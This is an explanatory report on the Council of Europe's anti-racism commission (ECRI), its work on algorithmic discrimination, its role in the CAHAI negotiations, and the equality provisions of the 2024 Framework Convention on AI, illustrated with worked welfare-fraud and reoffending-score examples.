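# ECRI and the Council of Europe's Standards on Artificial Intelligence

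## What is ECRI, and what has it said about AI?

The European Commission against Racism and Intolerance (ECRI) is the anti-racism monitor of the Council of Europe, the 46-member human rights organisation in Strasbourg. The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union, and ECRI, despite its name, is not part of the European Commission in Brussels. ECRI's experts examine how each member state deals with racism and intolerance and recommend changes. Since 2018 their work has also touched on artificial intelligence (AI), because public authorities and companies increasingly use automated systems to help decide where the police patrol, who gets a loan and who gets a job interview. Over roughly the same period, the Council of Europe's governments negotiated a treaty on AI, which they adopted in 2024, and a recommendation on equality and AI, which followed in March 2026. ECRI followed the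 work on both texts but did not write them.

### Mandate and tools

Heads of state and government decided to create ECRI at the Council of Europe's first summit, in Vienna, on 9 October 1993. On 13 June 2002 the Committee of Ministers, the organisation's decision-making body, made up of member governments, gave ECRI a statute. Each member state has one seat, but members serve in an individual capacity and take no instructions from their governments, as ECRI (2025) explains in its annual report for 2024.

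ECRI's mandate covers discrimination, violence and prejudice on grounds of "race", colour, language, religion, citizenship, national or ethnic origin, sexual orientation, gender identity and sex characteristics. The list does not include age, disability or discrimination against women as such. ECRI is therefore not the natural body to take up some of the best-known cases of biased software, which concern women.

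Country monitoring takes most of ECRI's time. A delegation visits the country, ECRI sends a draft report to the authorities for confidential comment, and then it adopts a final version. In the cycle that began in 2025, ECRI will check progress on two priority recommendations 18 months after each report comes out. ECRI also issues General Policy Recommendations to all member states on themes such as policing, school education and hate speech. It works closely with equality bodies, the national public institutions that promote equality and help victims of discrimination, and meets them at a seminar every year.

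### Binding texts, guidance and the committees behind them

None of these tools lets ECRI compel a government to do anything. Council of Europe treaties, such as the European Convention on Human Rights and the 2024 Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, bind the states that ratify them. Signing is only a first step. In a committee report, the Council of Europe (2026) records that the European Union ratified the Framework Convention on 15 May 2026, while Moldova, Canada and Israel were still working towards ratification. A recommendation of the Committee of Ministers sets out what governments have agreed to aim for, but it creates no treaty obligation. One on AI in education, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced in September, aims "to guide member states". ECRI's General Policy Recommendations are also guidance, but governments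 have not agreed to them beforehand.

However, part of ECRI's guidance has become law for EU members. In May 2024 the European Union adopted a directive with binding standards for equality bodies, and ECRI points out that those standards explicitly build on its General Policy Recommendation No. 2.

Several committees have worked on the AI texts. From 2019 to 2021, the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) examined whether a legal framework was feasible and what it might contain. Its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), negotiated the Framework Convention. The Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET) has been responsible for the convention since January 2026. The Steering Committee on Anti-discrimination, Diversity and Inclusion (CDADI) and the Gender Equality Commission (GEC) work on equality, and their joint expert committee,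 GEC/ADI-AI, drafted the 2026 recommendation.

ECRI consists of independent experts, while CDADI and the GEC consist of government representatives. The two kinds of body are easy to confuse, especially because ECRI has a representative in CDADI, which ECRI's *Hack the Hate 2026* (2026) describes as an "intergovernmental standard-setting body". A CDADI text reflects what governments could accept, whereas ECRI's own texts set out what its experts think governments ought to do.

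### The 2018 study and its sponsor

ECRI's involvement with AI began with *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2018), a study by the Dutch law professor Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius. He did what he calls a "quick scan" of the literature to establish where automated decisions discriminate, what the law already does about it and what should change.

Council of Europe pages differ on who commissioned the study. The study itself and the notice announcing it, the Council of Europe's *Discrimination, Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2019), mention only the organisation's Anti-discrimination Department. The Council of Europe's *AI and discrimination*, an overview of its standards and publications, says ECRI commissioned the work. So does ECRI's *Advancing equality in an era of democratic backsliding*, the programme of a 2025 seminar.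 Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, also cites it as a report for ECRI. These accounts are consistent if ECRI requested the study and the department managed it, but none of them states this. The study is good evidence of what ECRI wanted examined in 2018, but much weaker evidence of what ECRI itself thought, because the opinions in it are the author's.

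### How discrimination enters a system

Zuiderveen Borgesius draws on the American scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst to describe six ways an AI system can come to discriminate, only the last of which requires anyone to intend it.

Discrimination can start with the choice of what to predict. Suppose an employer wants software to pick out good employees from job applications, and defines "good" as "rarely late". Suppose also that poorer people seldom live in the city centre, so they travel further to work and are more often delayed by traffic jams and unreliable buses. If people with an immigrant background are on average poorer and live further out, this definition puts them at a disadvantage, even where they outperform their colleagues in everything else. This can happen without anyone entering ethnic origin into the system, and the employer may never have thought about it.

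The remaining routes run through the data or through the people who control them:

- Past decisions can carry prejudice into the labels on the training data. In the 1980s a British medical school built a program to sort applicants and based it on earlier admission files. The program went on to disadvantage women and people with an immigrant background, as the human selectors had done.
- Data collection can be lopsided. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely, they record more crime there, and a system trained on those records sends them back to record still more.
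- An organisation has to choose which features of a person to feed in. An employer who looks for degrees from famous, expensive universities may filter out groups who rarely attend them.
- A neutral item can stand in for a protected characteristic. A bank's system may find that people in a certain postcode default more often, and if the postcode tracks ethnic origin, refusing loans there harms one ethnic group.
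- Someone can use such a proxy deliberately, which is harder to detect than open discrimination.

As the postcode case shows, deleting "race" from a database does not solve the problem, because other data still contain the information. Those data are often relevant to the decision as well, so removing them may make the system fairer but less accurate. Some companies accept the loss of accuracy. One American firm that scores job applicants leaves out their distance from work, because neighbourhoods differ in racial make-up.

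People can disagree even about whether a system discriminates. COMPAS, a program used in parts of the United States, predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found in 2016 that, among defendants who did not reoffend, it had labelled Black defendants higher-risk almost twice as often as white ones. The company behind it disputed that this made the system unfair, and the dispute was largely about which standard of fairness to apply. Statisticians have shown that some standards are incompatible when reoffending rates differ between groups.

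Suppose, for example, that 50 of 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. In both groups, the system flags 80% of the people who will reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags do reoffend. It then wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in the first group who will not reoffend (20%), but only 4 of the 80 in the second (5%). So although its flags are equally accurate in both groups, people who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in the first.

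### What the law could do in 2018

Zuiderveen Borgesius considered non-discrimination law and data protection law the two most useful bodies of law. Non-discrimination law helps here because the European Court of Human Rights recognises indirect discrimination, where a neutral-looking rule disproportionately harms one group, and does not require proof of intent. The employer who penalises lateness could be discriminating indirectly.

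In practice, a claimant would struggle to prove a disproportionate effect. Doing so usually requires statistics, and a customer whom a bank's website turns down cannot see how it treats anyone else. The bank may then argue that its practice has an objective and reasonable justification, and the outcome of weighing its aims against its means is uncertain. Non-discrimination law also protects only listed characteristics. If an online shop charges more to people who use a particular web browser, and browser choice does not correlate with any protected characteristic, the law does not apply, however unfair the result.

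Data protection law fills some of these gaps. It requires organisations to be open about how they use personal data and to assess the impact of risky uses beforehand. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts certain decisions based solely on automated processing. The Council of Europe's own data protection treaty, Convention 108 as revised in 2018, seemed to go further on one point. It lets people ask for the reasoning behind data processing whose results are applied to them, even if a machine did not make the decision alone. But regulators had few resources, and the law does not cover a predictive model until somebody applies it to a person. The law's strict limits on holding data about ethnicity can also leave an organisation without the data it needs to test a system for ethnic bias.

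Zuiderveen Borgesius concluded that new rules were probably necessary and should be written sector by sector. Wrong predictions do more harm in criminal justice, where they can send someone to jail, than in online pricing, where they usually cost a customer some money. For each sector, he proposed asking which values the existing rules protect, how AI threatens those values, and whether the law needs to change. The Council of Europe's governments later chose a general treaty instead.

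He advised ECRI and equality bodies to bring in computer scientists, work with data protection authorities and academics, help develop a human rights impact assessment for AI, and press for better regulation. He also suggested a working party on AI and discrimination. In his view, equality bodies should have a say before public authorities buy or introduce a system, and should take test cases to court where national law allows. He recommended that states give equality bodies and data protection authorities enough money and investigative power, fund research, and consider allowing public authorities to use only systems that outsiders can audit.

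### ECRI's own statements since then

ECRI discussed AI in its annual report for 2019. According to Leblanc's summary for the news service Agence Europe, *Commission against Racism is alarmed at situation in Europe*, ECRI reported that deliberate discrimination through AI was still rare, but that unintentional and indirect cases were multiplying, partly because of a lack of mechanisms to detect and prevent them. Zuiderveen Borgesius similarly thinks accidental discrimination is probably more common. ECRI's chair at the time, Maria Daniella Marouda, expected the issue to grow and pointed to facial recognition.

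ECRI returned to facial recognition in its report for 2024, in a chapter on racial profiling by police. It noted concerns about police plans to use the technology extensively, and cited research from some member states on the danger of misidentifying people or wrongly treating them as suspects, which was significantly higher for groups who already face discrimination. The 2018 study had illustrated the scale of such disparities with one test of commercial software that predicts a person's gender from a photograph. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. ECRI asked for "adequate safeguards" when police introduce such technology, but did not specify them or call for a ban.

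ECRI's seminar with equality bodies in Strasbourg in October 2025 produced much more detailed demands. One panel, on algorithmic bias and racial profiling, included speakers from the Finnish and Dutch equality institutions, Equinet (the European network of equality bodies) and the European Network Against Racism, a civil society group. According to ECRI's *Annual Seminar with Equality Bodies* (2026), Finnish law requires equality impact assessments, but authorities often introduce automated systems before completing them. Panellists also warned that a system trained on past policing data may treat discriminatory practices as "effective".

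The panel then made seven recommendations to policy-makers. Authorities should assess the effect on equality before using any AI system that affects individuals, and halt deployment where they find a risk of discrimination. Equality bodies should be able to test systems independently and open investigations without waiting for a complaint, which would help people like the bank customer who cannot know how others were treated. The panel also called for responsible collection of equality data, which partly addresses the conflict that Zuiderveen Borgesius had seen in data protection law. ECRI's Secretariat wrote the event report, but the recommendations are the panel's and ECRI has not formally adopted them.

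In its report for 2025, which concentrates on hate speech, ECRI (2026) noted promising uses of AI to detect, report and moderate hate speech online. It found that these tools were still little used, and thought they could make the handling of such content more effective, given rigorous human oversight, transparency and proper safeguards. The Council of Europe's press release, *Alarming levels of hate speech*, went a little further and listed "harnessing" AI among the key lines of action. In the release, ECRI's current chair, Bertil Cottier, spoke of AI's "real promise", together with strong human oversight and clear reporting channels.

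ECRI has not adopted a General Policy Recommendation on AI. Its report for 2025 lists 17 recommendations, the latest of which, from June 2023, is on intolerance against LGBTI people. The closest in subject are No. 6 (2000), on racist material on the internet, and No. 11 (2007), on policing. The only revision under way concerns school education. ECRI's more recent announcements, headed by *Council of Europe anti-racism Commission to prepare report on Switzerland* (2026), run to mid-November 2026 and are almost all about country visits and reports. The common themes of the current monitoring cycle are hate speech and hate crime, and equal treatment in education and health care. ECRI can still choose to examine a biased police or welfare algorithm, but as a topic specific to one country.

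## How did ECRI take part in CAHAI and in the treaty negotiations?

ECRI took part in CAHAI, the committee that did the preparatory work for the treaty, but could not vote. Its representatives attended at least three of CAHAI's six plenary meetings. At one of them, in December 2020, the committee revised its feasibility study to reflect a comment from ECRI about discrimination. The meeting report does not record the comment, and several governments and other bodies had also raised discrimination, so it is hard to trace any particular provision to ECRI. In 2023 governments moved the drafting of the treaty to a group that ECRI could not join.

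### CAHAI's task and who took the decisions

The Committee of Ministers set up CAHAI on 11 September 2019 to examine "the feasibility and potential elements of a legal framework" for AI, according to the mandate quoted in *The Council of Europe's Feasibility Study on AI*, a commentary on CAHAI's work. CAHAI had to consult widely, and the framework had to rest on what the organisation already required of its members in human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It produced a feasibility study in December 2020 and a list of possible elements in December 2021.

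Three working groups did most of the preparation. The Policy Development Group drafted the feasibility study, the Legal Frameworks Group worked on what a legal text might contain, and the Consultations and Outreach Group ran a public consultation. None of them was negotiating a treaty. CAHAI's chair, Gregor Strojin of Slovenia, reminded delegations in December 2020 that the study was a policy document, and Russia (then a member state) and Sweden pointed out that the Committee of Ministers would decide what form any legal instrument took.

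Only member states could take decisions. Other Council of Europe bodies, including ECRI, the GEC and CDADI, attended as "participants", while companies, civil society groups and some non-member states attended as "observers". Both groups could speak and send written comments.

Member states also controlled who could observe. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2020) on the July 2020 plenary, members had to agree unanimously to admit an observer, or two-thirds of them could ask the Committee of Ministers to decide. At that meeting, the free expression group Article 19, the European Broadcasting Union and Women at the Table, which works on gender and technology, all failed to win enough support, although twelve other organisations had recently been admitted.

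Although ECRI had no vote, it could get a sentence in CAHAI's study changed if no government objected, because CAHAI settled the wording by agreement after hearing from everyone present.

### Who raised discrimination first

CAHAI was discussing biased systems well before December 2020. At the July plenary, Jana Novohradska, a Slovak official and CAHAI's Gender Equality Rapporteur, called for "egalitarian" data and algorithms. She cited cases in which AI systems had copied existing bias against women and other groups. She argued that bias is difficult to prevent in real life, but that people can identify, evaluate and, if necessary, remove it in an AI system. She also warned that women made up only 12% of the AI sector and that their number was falling.

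CAHAI confirmed in response that every chapter of the feasibility study should take gender into account, and that this was not the rapporteur's responsibility alone. This is a clearer commitment than any CAHAI is known to have given ECRI. The GEC's representative supported Novohradska, and the Advisory Council on Youth, another Council of Europe body, asked for an "intersectional" perspective, which considers how characteristics such as sex and ethnic origin combine. The Council of Europe's report on the meeting does not mention ECRI, but it has no attendance list, so ECRI may have been there without speaking.

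Outside groups also commented on drafts of the study. In September Homo Digitalis (2020), a Greek digital rights organisation, sent suggestions on Chapter 7, which was to set out the main elements of a legal framework. It also endorsed submissions from the campaign group Access Now and the Conference of INGOs, which represents non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe.

The Policy Development Group then reviewed the draft on 15 and 16 October. According to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2020), some delegates argued that AI always discriminates in some way, because it inherently makes distinctions. A bank's system that separates likely from unlikely defaulters does this even when it treats ethnic groups identically. The group therefore agreed that the study should refer to "unjust or illegal discrimination". Other delegates wanted a duty of care to prevent bias, or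 pointed out that AI could also help check human decisions for bias.

This wording mattered because it tied the study to the legal idea of discrimination instead of the statistical one. ECRI does not seem to have been present when the group chose it, since the list of participants includes the GEC but neither ECRI nor CDADI. ECRI could still have commented in writing.

### What ECRI asked for in December 2020

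ECRI sent its largest known delegation to the online plenary held on 15–17 December 2020 to finalise the study. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2021) lists four people: Bertil Cottier, now ECRI's chair; Tena Šimonović Einwalter, then Croatia's Deputy Ombudswoman; Zeynep Usal-Kanzler, a Council of Europe lawyer; and Mats Lindberg, a programme adviser.

The report's account of the discussion mentions ECRI twice, first in connection with Chapter 4, which covers the Council of Europe's existing AI work. ECRI and the youth council requested "minor changes and additions" to this chapter. The Policy Development Group had decided in October to shorten it, so other bodies had good reason to check how it described their activities. ECRI may have wanted a reference to the 2018 study by Zuiderveen Borgesius, but this is a guess. In any case, changes to a background chapter would have had little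 effect on the content of a future treaty.

Chapter 7 was more important. CAHAI revised it "upon a common agreement" to reflect comments from delegations, and the secretariat noted the subject and author of each comment. ECRI's was on discrimination, Poland's on liability, the youth council's on disinformation, the International Bar Association's on due diligence, and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch's on the responsibility of public authorities. ECRI was one of several contributors whose points went into the chapter, and it had no more formal power than AlgorithmWatch.

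This is good evidence that ECRI influenced the study, because the secretariat had no obvious reason to credit ECRI otherwise. It does not show that ECRI introduced the subject, since the Policy Development Group had already debated discrimination under Chapter 7 in October. ECRI could have added a new obligation, widened a list of grounds or corrected a phrase.

Nor was it the only one to press the point that week:

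- Ireland asked for the study's references to discrimination to cover as many grounds as possible, including LGBTQI+ people, disability and religion. It also wanted the study to mention intersectional discrimination and proxy discrimination, as in the postcode example.
- Novohradska was pleased that the text included a gender perspective, but noted a lack of gender data.
- The European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights named equality and non-discrimination as one of its main areas of concern.

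Ireland's request, the most detailed of these, concerned Chapter 3, on opportunities and risks. All the grounds of discrimination it lists except disability fall within ECRI's mandate. Proxy discrimination had also been central to the 2018 study, but the plenary report attributes the point only to Ireland.

Some governments were more cautious. Russia wanted common definitions of terms such as "unjust bias" and "unjust discrimination", and suggested looking to international technical standards. The Netherlands wanted the study to separate existing rights from new ones, and to justify each new one as necessary, useful and proportionate. Non-discrimination could pass that test more easily than most proposals, because the European Convention on Human Rights already protects it. This may help explain why ECRI's comment met no recorded opposition.

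The report is a summary, not a transcript, and it contains small errors. For example, it places Novohradska in the Czech delegation, but its own list of participants puts her in the Slovak one. At the next plenary, one delegation asked for a correction to the report's account of the study's conclusion.

### The argument over a binding treaty

Most of the open disagreement in December was about whether the study should favour a treaty. Marija Pejčinović Burić, the Council of Europe's Secretary General, opened the meeting by welcoming the draft. According to notes in Istanbul Bilgi University's *CAHAI 3rd Plenary Meeting* (2020), she explained that the draft called for further action because existing rules were insufficient.

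Belgium, Germany, Hungary, Poland and Russia supported a binding instrument, possibly combined with non-binding ones. The Netherlands, Sweden, Canada and Israel wanted the study to present the options as alternatives without recommending any. The Netherlands argued that binding rules are not necessarily the most effective, and that working from the bottom up would show which rules were needed and at what level. Access Now replied, in effect, that AI already had plenty of soft law and that the Council of Europe could now create the first far-reaching binding instrument.

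CAHAI compromised by agreeing to work on the elements of an "appropriate legal framework", which could include a binding instrument as well as non-binding ones. Delegations then adopted the study unanimously. The Council of Europe's report does not show ECRI taking a side on whether the framework should include a binding instrument, although this would decide whether governments had any legal duty to act on ECRI's concerns.

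The adopted study, CAHAI(2020)23, treats non-discrimination as one of the main principles in Chapter 7. It states that the right to non-discrimination covers intersectional discrimination, and warns that AI can also sort people unfairly in new ways that the law does not traditionally cover. It proposes that states apply the highest level of scrutiny to AI in areas such as policing, justice, migration, health and employment, and have systems independently audited for discriminatory effects before deployment. It also proposes requiring developers and users of AI to address gaps in data on gender.

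These proposals fit ECRI's concerns well, especially on policing and migration. But the reference to intersectional discrimination also matches what Ireland and the youth council had wanted, and the reference to gender data matches Novohradska's complaint.

### ECRI's presence in 2021

CAHAI spent its last year turning the study into elements of a legal framework. ECRI and the two intergovernmental equality committees continued to attend. The table shows how many people from each body were on the attendance lists of four meetings. The figures for February 2021 come from the Council of Europe's *Abridged Meeting Report* (2021), and those for the final plenary that year come from its *List of Participants* (2021).

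| Meeting | ECRI | GEC | CDADI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Development Group, October 2020 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Third plenary, December 2020 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Fourth plenary, February 2021 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Sixth plenary, November–December 2021 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Cottier and Usal-Kanzler represented ECRI at both 2021 meetings in the table. Sending the same people twice suggests that ECRI took the work seriously, but attendance alone does not show that it had influence, since dozens of other people from governments, companies and civil society followed the same meetings.

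The reports on the February and July plenaries do not mention any intervention by ECRI. However, both are abridged and mostly refer to "some delegations" or "one delegation" without naming them, so an intervention like the one in December could easily have gone unrecorded.

Two of the July discussions were particularly relevant to ECRI. The first concerned a model that the Policy Development Group was preparing for assessing how an AI system affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Zuiderveen Borgesius had urged ECRI to help develop such an assessment, but the recorded calls for one in CAHAI came from others. The Conference of INGOs had argued in July 2020 that all applications should be assessed, not only those that look risky at first sight. Access Now had added that self-assessment could not ensure respect for fundamental rights.

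According to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Meeting Report and List of Decisions* (2021), most delegations at the July 2021 meeting supported the group's approach. Some wanted the assessment to also cover the benefits of AI, but most thought it should focus on risks. One delegation complained that the group's treatment of facial recognition was one-sided.

The other discussion was about public administration, where delegations leaned towards general provisions in a binding text, with the details left to later instruments for particular sectors. This postponed much of what matters most to ECRI. A general duty not to discriminate covers both a police force and a benefits office, but it does not specify what either should test or when either should stop using a system.

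CAHAI adopted its second main output, *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence*, at its final plenary. The document recommended a binding treaty of general scope, with additional instruments for specific sectors. It proposed a provision on equal treatment and non-discrimination, to keep unjustified bias out of AI systems and prevent discriminatory effects when people use them. It also proposed protecting gender equality and the rights of people in vulnerable situations throughout a system's life. These equality proposals were much less specific than the feasibility study, which called for independent audits before deployment.

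### The closed drafting group

The CAI replaced CAHAI in January 2022, and that summer the Committee of Ministers asked it to negotiate a binding treaty. Its chair was Thomas Schneider, a Swiss diplomat who had served on CAHAI's bureau. Its plenary meetings, like CAHAI's, included member states, participants and observers. In January 2023, however, it gave the drafting to a smaller group open only to potential parties to the treaty, which in practice meant states and the European Union.

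Civil society organisations objected that the committee had invited them in to help protect human rights but was now excluding them while governments negotiated the wording. They argued that by the time a text came back to the plenary, any change would mean reopening a compromise. The case for the closed group was that governments negotiate more freely when outsiders cannot see their opening positions, and that observers could still comment in the plenary, which had to approve the result.

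Both arguments have some force, but the arrangement clearly made it harder for outsiders to affect the text. In December 2020 ECRI commented on a chapter, and CAHAI revised it by common agreement at the same meeting. Under the new procedure ECRI could not attend the equivalent discussion, because a monitoring body cannot become a party to a treaty. To change the wording, ECRI had to persuade a government to take up its point or wait for the plenary.

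The GEC and CDADI had no seats in the drafting group either, but their members work for governments that did and could brief their own countries' negotiators. ECRI's members did not have this access because they do not represent their governments. The CAI finished the draft treaty in March 2024.

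## What does the Framework Convention require on equality?

The Framework Convention requires states to take measures so that AI systems respect equality and the prohibition of discrimination. It mostly applies existing discrimination law to AI instead of creating new rights. Its main additions are procedural, such as duties to assess risks and to let people challenge decisions. These duties apply in full to public authorities, but each state can choose whether to extend them to private companies.

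The Framework Convention (Council of Europe, 2024) opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and three of its 36 articles deal directly with equality. Its explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) is the best public guide to what the negotiators meant, though it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

### Articles 10, 17 and 18

Article 10 is the main equality provision. Its first paragraph requires states to "adopt or maintain measures with a view to ensuring" that activities throughout an AI system's life, from design to retirement, respect equality, including gender equality, and the prohibition of discrimination. This duty to act is binding, but it does not guarantee that every system will be free of discrimination. Because states may "maintain" measures, they can rely on existing laws if those are good enough.

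The paragraph ends with the words "as provided under applicable international and domestic law", which tie the duty to existing law. The treaty therefore has no definition of discrimination of its own, and states' duties differ. For example, Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights binds every Council of Europe member, but prohibits discrimination only in the enjoyment of that convention's rights. Protocol No. 12 extends the prohibition to any right set out in national law, but only some members have ratified it. Neither binds non-member states such as Canada.

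According to the explanatory report, a government cannot defend a discriminatory system by pointing to weak national law. The Convention's references to domestic law do not excuse a state from its international obligations, and they should be read as covering only domestic rules that protect people better than international law does.

The second paragraph of Article 10 goes beyond banning discrimination by committing states to action "aimed at overcoming inequalities to achieve fair, just and equitable outcomes". According to the explanatory report, states should address structural and historical inequalities as well as preventing people from being treated worse without good reason. But the paragraph sets no target and names no measure, and it applies only "in line with" a state's existing human rights obligations. It would therefore be hard to show that a state had broken it, unless the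 state had done almost nothing.

The drafters also listed ways bias can enter a system. Most resemble those Zuiderveen Borgesius described in 2018, such as unrepresentative training data. One addition is automation bias, where officials trust a system's output too much and ignore their own contrary judgement.

Article 17 requires states to carry out the treaty without discrimination on any ground. For example, if a state created a complaints procedure for people harmed by AI but opened it only to its own citizens, a foreign resident could object under Article 17 even if the AI system itself was fair.

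Article 18 is the weakest of the three. It requires states to "take due account" of the specific needs and vulnerabilities of children and persons with disabilities. For instance, a state writing rules on automated job interviews would have to consider applicants with speech impairments, but Article 18 does not prescribe what the state should do for them.

### How the wording changed in 2023

The Council of Europe's CAI published three drafts in 2023. The *Revised Zero Draft* (2023), dated 6 January, was the chair's starting point. The *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) followed in July, after a first reading, and the *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) followed in December, after a second reading.

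| Text | Basic duty on equality | Duty to reduce inequalities | Grounds of discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Ensure that AI respects equality | None | Listed, including combinations |
| July 2023 | Take measures aimed at equality and non-discrimination | States "called upon" to adopt special measures | Same list, plus gender identity |
| December 2023 | Adopt or maintain measures, as existing law provides | States undertake to adopt measures | No list |
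| Final treaty | Same in substance | States undertake to adopt or maintain measures | No list |

The final article weakened the basic duty in one respect, because states no longer have to "ensure" the result. But the January wording applied only in accordance with each state's domestic law, while the final one also refers to international law and explicitly mentions the prohibition of discrimination.

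The duty to reduce inequalities became stronger during drafting. The January draft did not include it, the July draft invited states to act, and by December it was a commitment. Some of the wording became weaker, however. The July draft referred to "eliminating" inequalities through "special measures", a human rights term for steps such as quotas that favour a disadvantaged group. The final text refers to "overcoming" them and drops the word "special". The words "or maintain", added in 2024, let states count programmes they already run.

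The list of grounds was the clearest loss for the people ECRI works to protect. It named race, colour, language, religion, national origin, sexual orientation and, from July, gender identity, and covered combinations of them. The July draft shows that negotiators had provisionally agreed on this list, but they had removed it by December.

The reason is not public. In her legal analysis of the treaty, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova (2025) reports that she asked the CAI's secretariat about the negotiating documents and learned that states' positions are not publicly accessible.

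Omitting gender identity and combined grounds of discrimination may have only a modest legal effect, because most human rights treaties have open-ended lists of protected grounds that courts can extend. However, naming them would have settled whether they are covered for states whose existing obligations are less clear.

### Which systems and users the treaty covers

The treaty covers systems that infer from their input how to produce predictions, recommendations, decisions or other content. The explanatory report distinguishes these from simpler software that only follows rules written by people.

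Public authorities must comply with the whole treaty, and so must companies acting on their behalf, such as a contractor hired by a city.

For other private companies, a state must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It must declare whether it will apply the treaty's main chapters to them or take "other appropriate measures", and it can change its declaration at any time. These measures can be administrative or even voluntary. Norway has chosen to apply the treaty's rules to these companies, according to Stoyanova.

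This was a substantial retreat from the January 2023 draft, which applied to both public and private actors. The December draft still included that broader scope as one of three options for negotiators. The drafters expect states that choose other measures to develop their approach over time, but the treaty sets no deadline.

States also do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law. The treaty covers ordinary policing where national security is not at stake. It would therefore apply to software that predicts burglaries, but a state could exclude a system that screens travellers for terrorism. If a system used ethnic profiling to single out one minority, a government could exclude it by classifying it as a security tool. Human rights law would still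 prohibit the discrimination, but the treaty's duties to assess and document the system would not apply.

Civil society groups had called for no blanket exemptions for national security or defence, in a joint statement that the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) announced in *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023). ECNL represented non-governmental organisations in the CAI. The treaty exempts national security only conditionally, but it excludes national defence altogether. The explanatory report notes that the Council of Europe's statute also excludes national defence.

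### Risk assessment, remedies and oversight

Article 16 requires states to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and reducing the risks of AI. These measures must take account of the treaty's principles, which include equality, so a proper assessment has to look for discrimination. The assessment must continue throughout the system's life, because a system can become unfair after launch.

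States choose the method. They must require testing before a system is first used, but only "where appropriate". The explanatory report adds that testing may include giving independent auditors access to parts of a system. This is much weaker than the independent audits that CAHAI's feasibility study proposed.

The provision on bans also became weaker. The July 2023 draft would have required states to create mechanisms for a moratorium, a ban or another appropriate response to uses of AI incompatible with human rights. Under the final text, a state must assess whether it needs such a measure, and it decides for itself which uses are incompatible.

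Articles 14 and 15 deal with remedies. States must ensure that systems that could significantly affect human rights are documented, and that authorised bodies and, where appropriate, affected people receive the documentation. It must contain enough information for people to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed", and they must be able to complain to a competent authority. States have discretion over what counts as "significantly" and "substantially".

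The January 2023 draft contained a right to human review. The final treaty refers instead to effective procedural guarantees, and only the explanatory report says these should include, for instance, human oversight.

Each state must also appoint at least one body to oversee compliance. The body must work independently and impartially, with the necessary powers, expertise and resources. A state may appoint its equality body but does not have to. If it chooses another institution, it must promote co-operation with existing human rights bodies where practicable.

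Governments handle follow-up at international level through the Conference of the Parties, which is made up of representatives of the states and organisations that have joined. The conference can discuss problems and make non-binding recommendations. Each party must report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. The treaty does not provide for individual complaints to the conference or for an independent expert body that visits countries as ECRI does.

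### A welfare office's fraud score

European welfare offices already use systems of this kind. *Legal Protection Against Algorithmic Discrimination in Europe* (Xenidis, 2025), a report for the Council of Europe, describes a French system that predicts fraud and errors among people who receive family benefits. A case before France's highest administrative court alleges that it discriminates by sex, family status, age and disability. In the Netherlands, an algorithm wrongly marked people who received childcare benefits as fraudsters, and they struggled to find out why.

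Suppose that a welfare office in a state bound by the treaty has 10,000 claimants, of whom 2,000 were born abroad. It uses a score, trained on past investigations, to choose whom to investigate. The results are as follows:

| | Born abroad | Born in the country |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Flagged for investigation | 300 (15%) | 400 (5%) |
| Fraud found among those flagged | 30 (10%) | 80 (20%) |

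Foreign-born claimants are three times as likely to be flagged, but investigators find fraud half as often in their cases. This suggests the score overstates their risk, perhaps because past investigators concentrated on immigrants.

The treaty applies because the office is a public authority and its score is learned from data. The state must have a process to identify the risk of such a disparity, monitor it and respond adequately. The explanatory report names the distribution of welfare benefits as an area where AI could affect human rights. But the treaty does not set a maximum acceptable disparity or require the office to switch the system off.

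Whether the score is unlawful depends on existing discrimination law. Country of birth is closely related to national and ethnic origin, so a claimant could allege indirect discrimination. The office would reply that it has a legitimate interest in detecting fraud, but it would struggle to justify this score because the extra investigations of foreign-born people are less productive. Under Article 10(2), the state should also address the cause, for example by correcting the investigation records used for training.

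A flagged claimant who loses benefits should be able to get enough information to contest the decision. The office may object that the score only started the investigation and that a caseworker made the decision. The state's own rules would then determine whether the score "substantially informed" the outcome. If the caseworker relied heavily on the score, the argument for applying Article 14 is strong.

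If national remedies fail, the claimant cannot take the case to the Conference of the Parties. They may be able to go to the European Court of Human Rights, but they would have to rely on the European Convention on Human Rights.

Suppose a private insurer uses a similar score to decide which claims to investigate, and again flags foreign-born customers more often. If the state has chosen to apply the treaty's main chapters to companies, it must provide for much the same risk assessment, information and complaints procedures. If it has chosen other measures, it must still address the risk, but might do so through existing insurance supervision or an industry code. A customer might then have no specific way to find out about the score. Ordinary discrimination law would still apply wherever it covers private services. If the insurer were running a public scheme for the government, the rules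 for public authorities would apply.

### Criticism and replies

The equality bodies' network Equinet and its counterpart for national human rights institutions, ENNHRI, told the CAI in a joint statement that the draft lacked sufficient safeguards to make AI systems comply with human rights, as Equinet's *Safeguarding equality in Europe* explains. They wanted stronger oversight and enforcement both nationally and at the Council of Europe.

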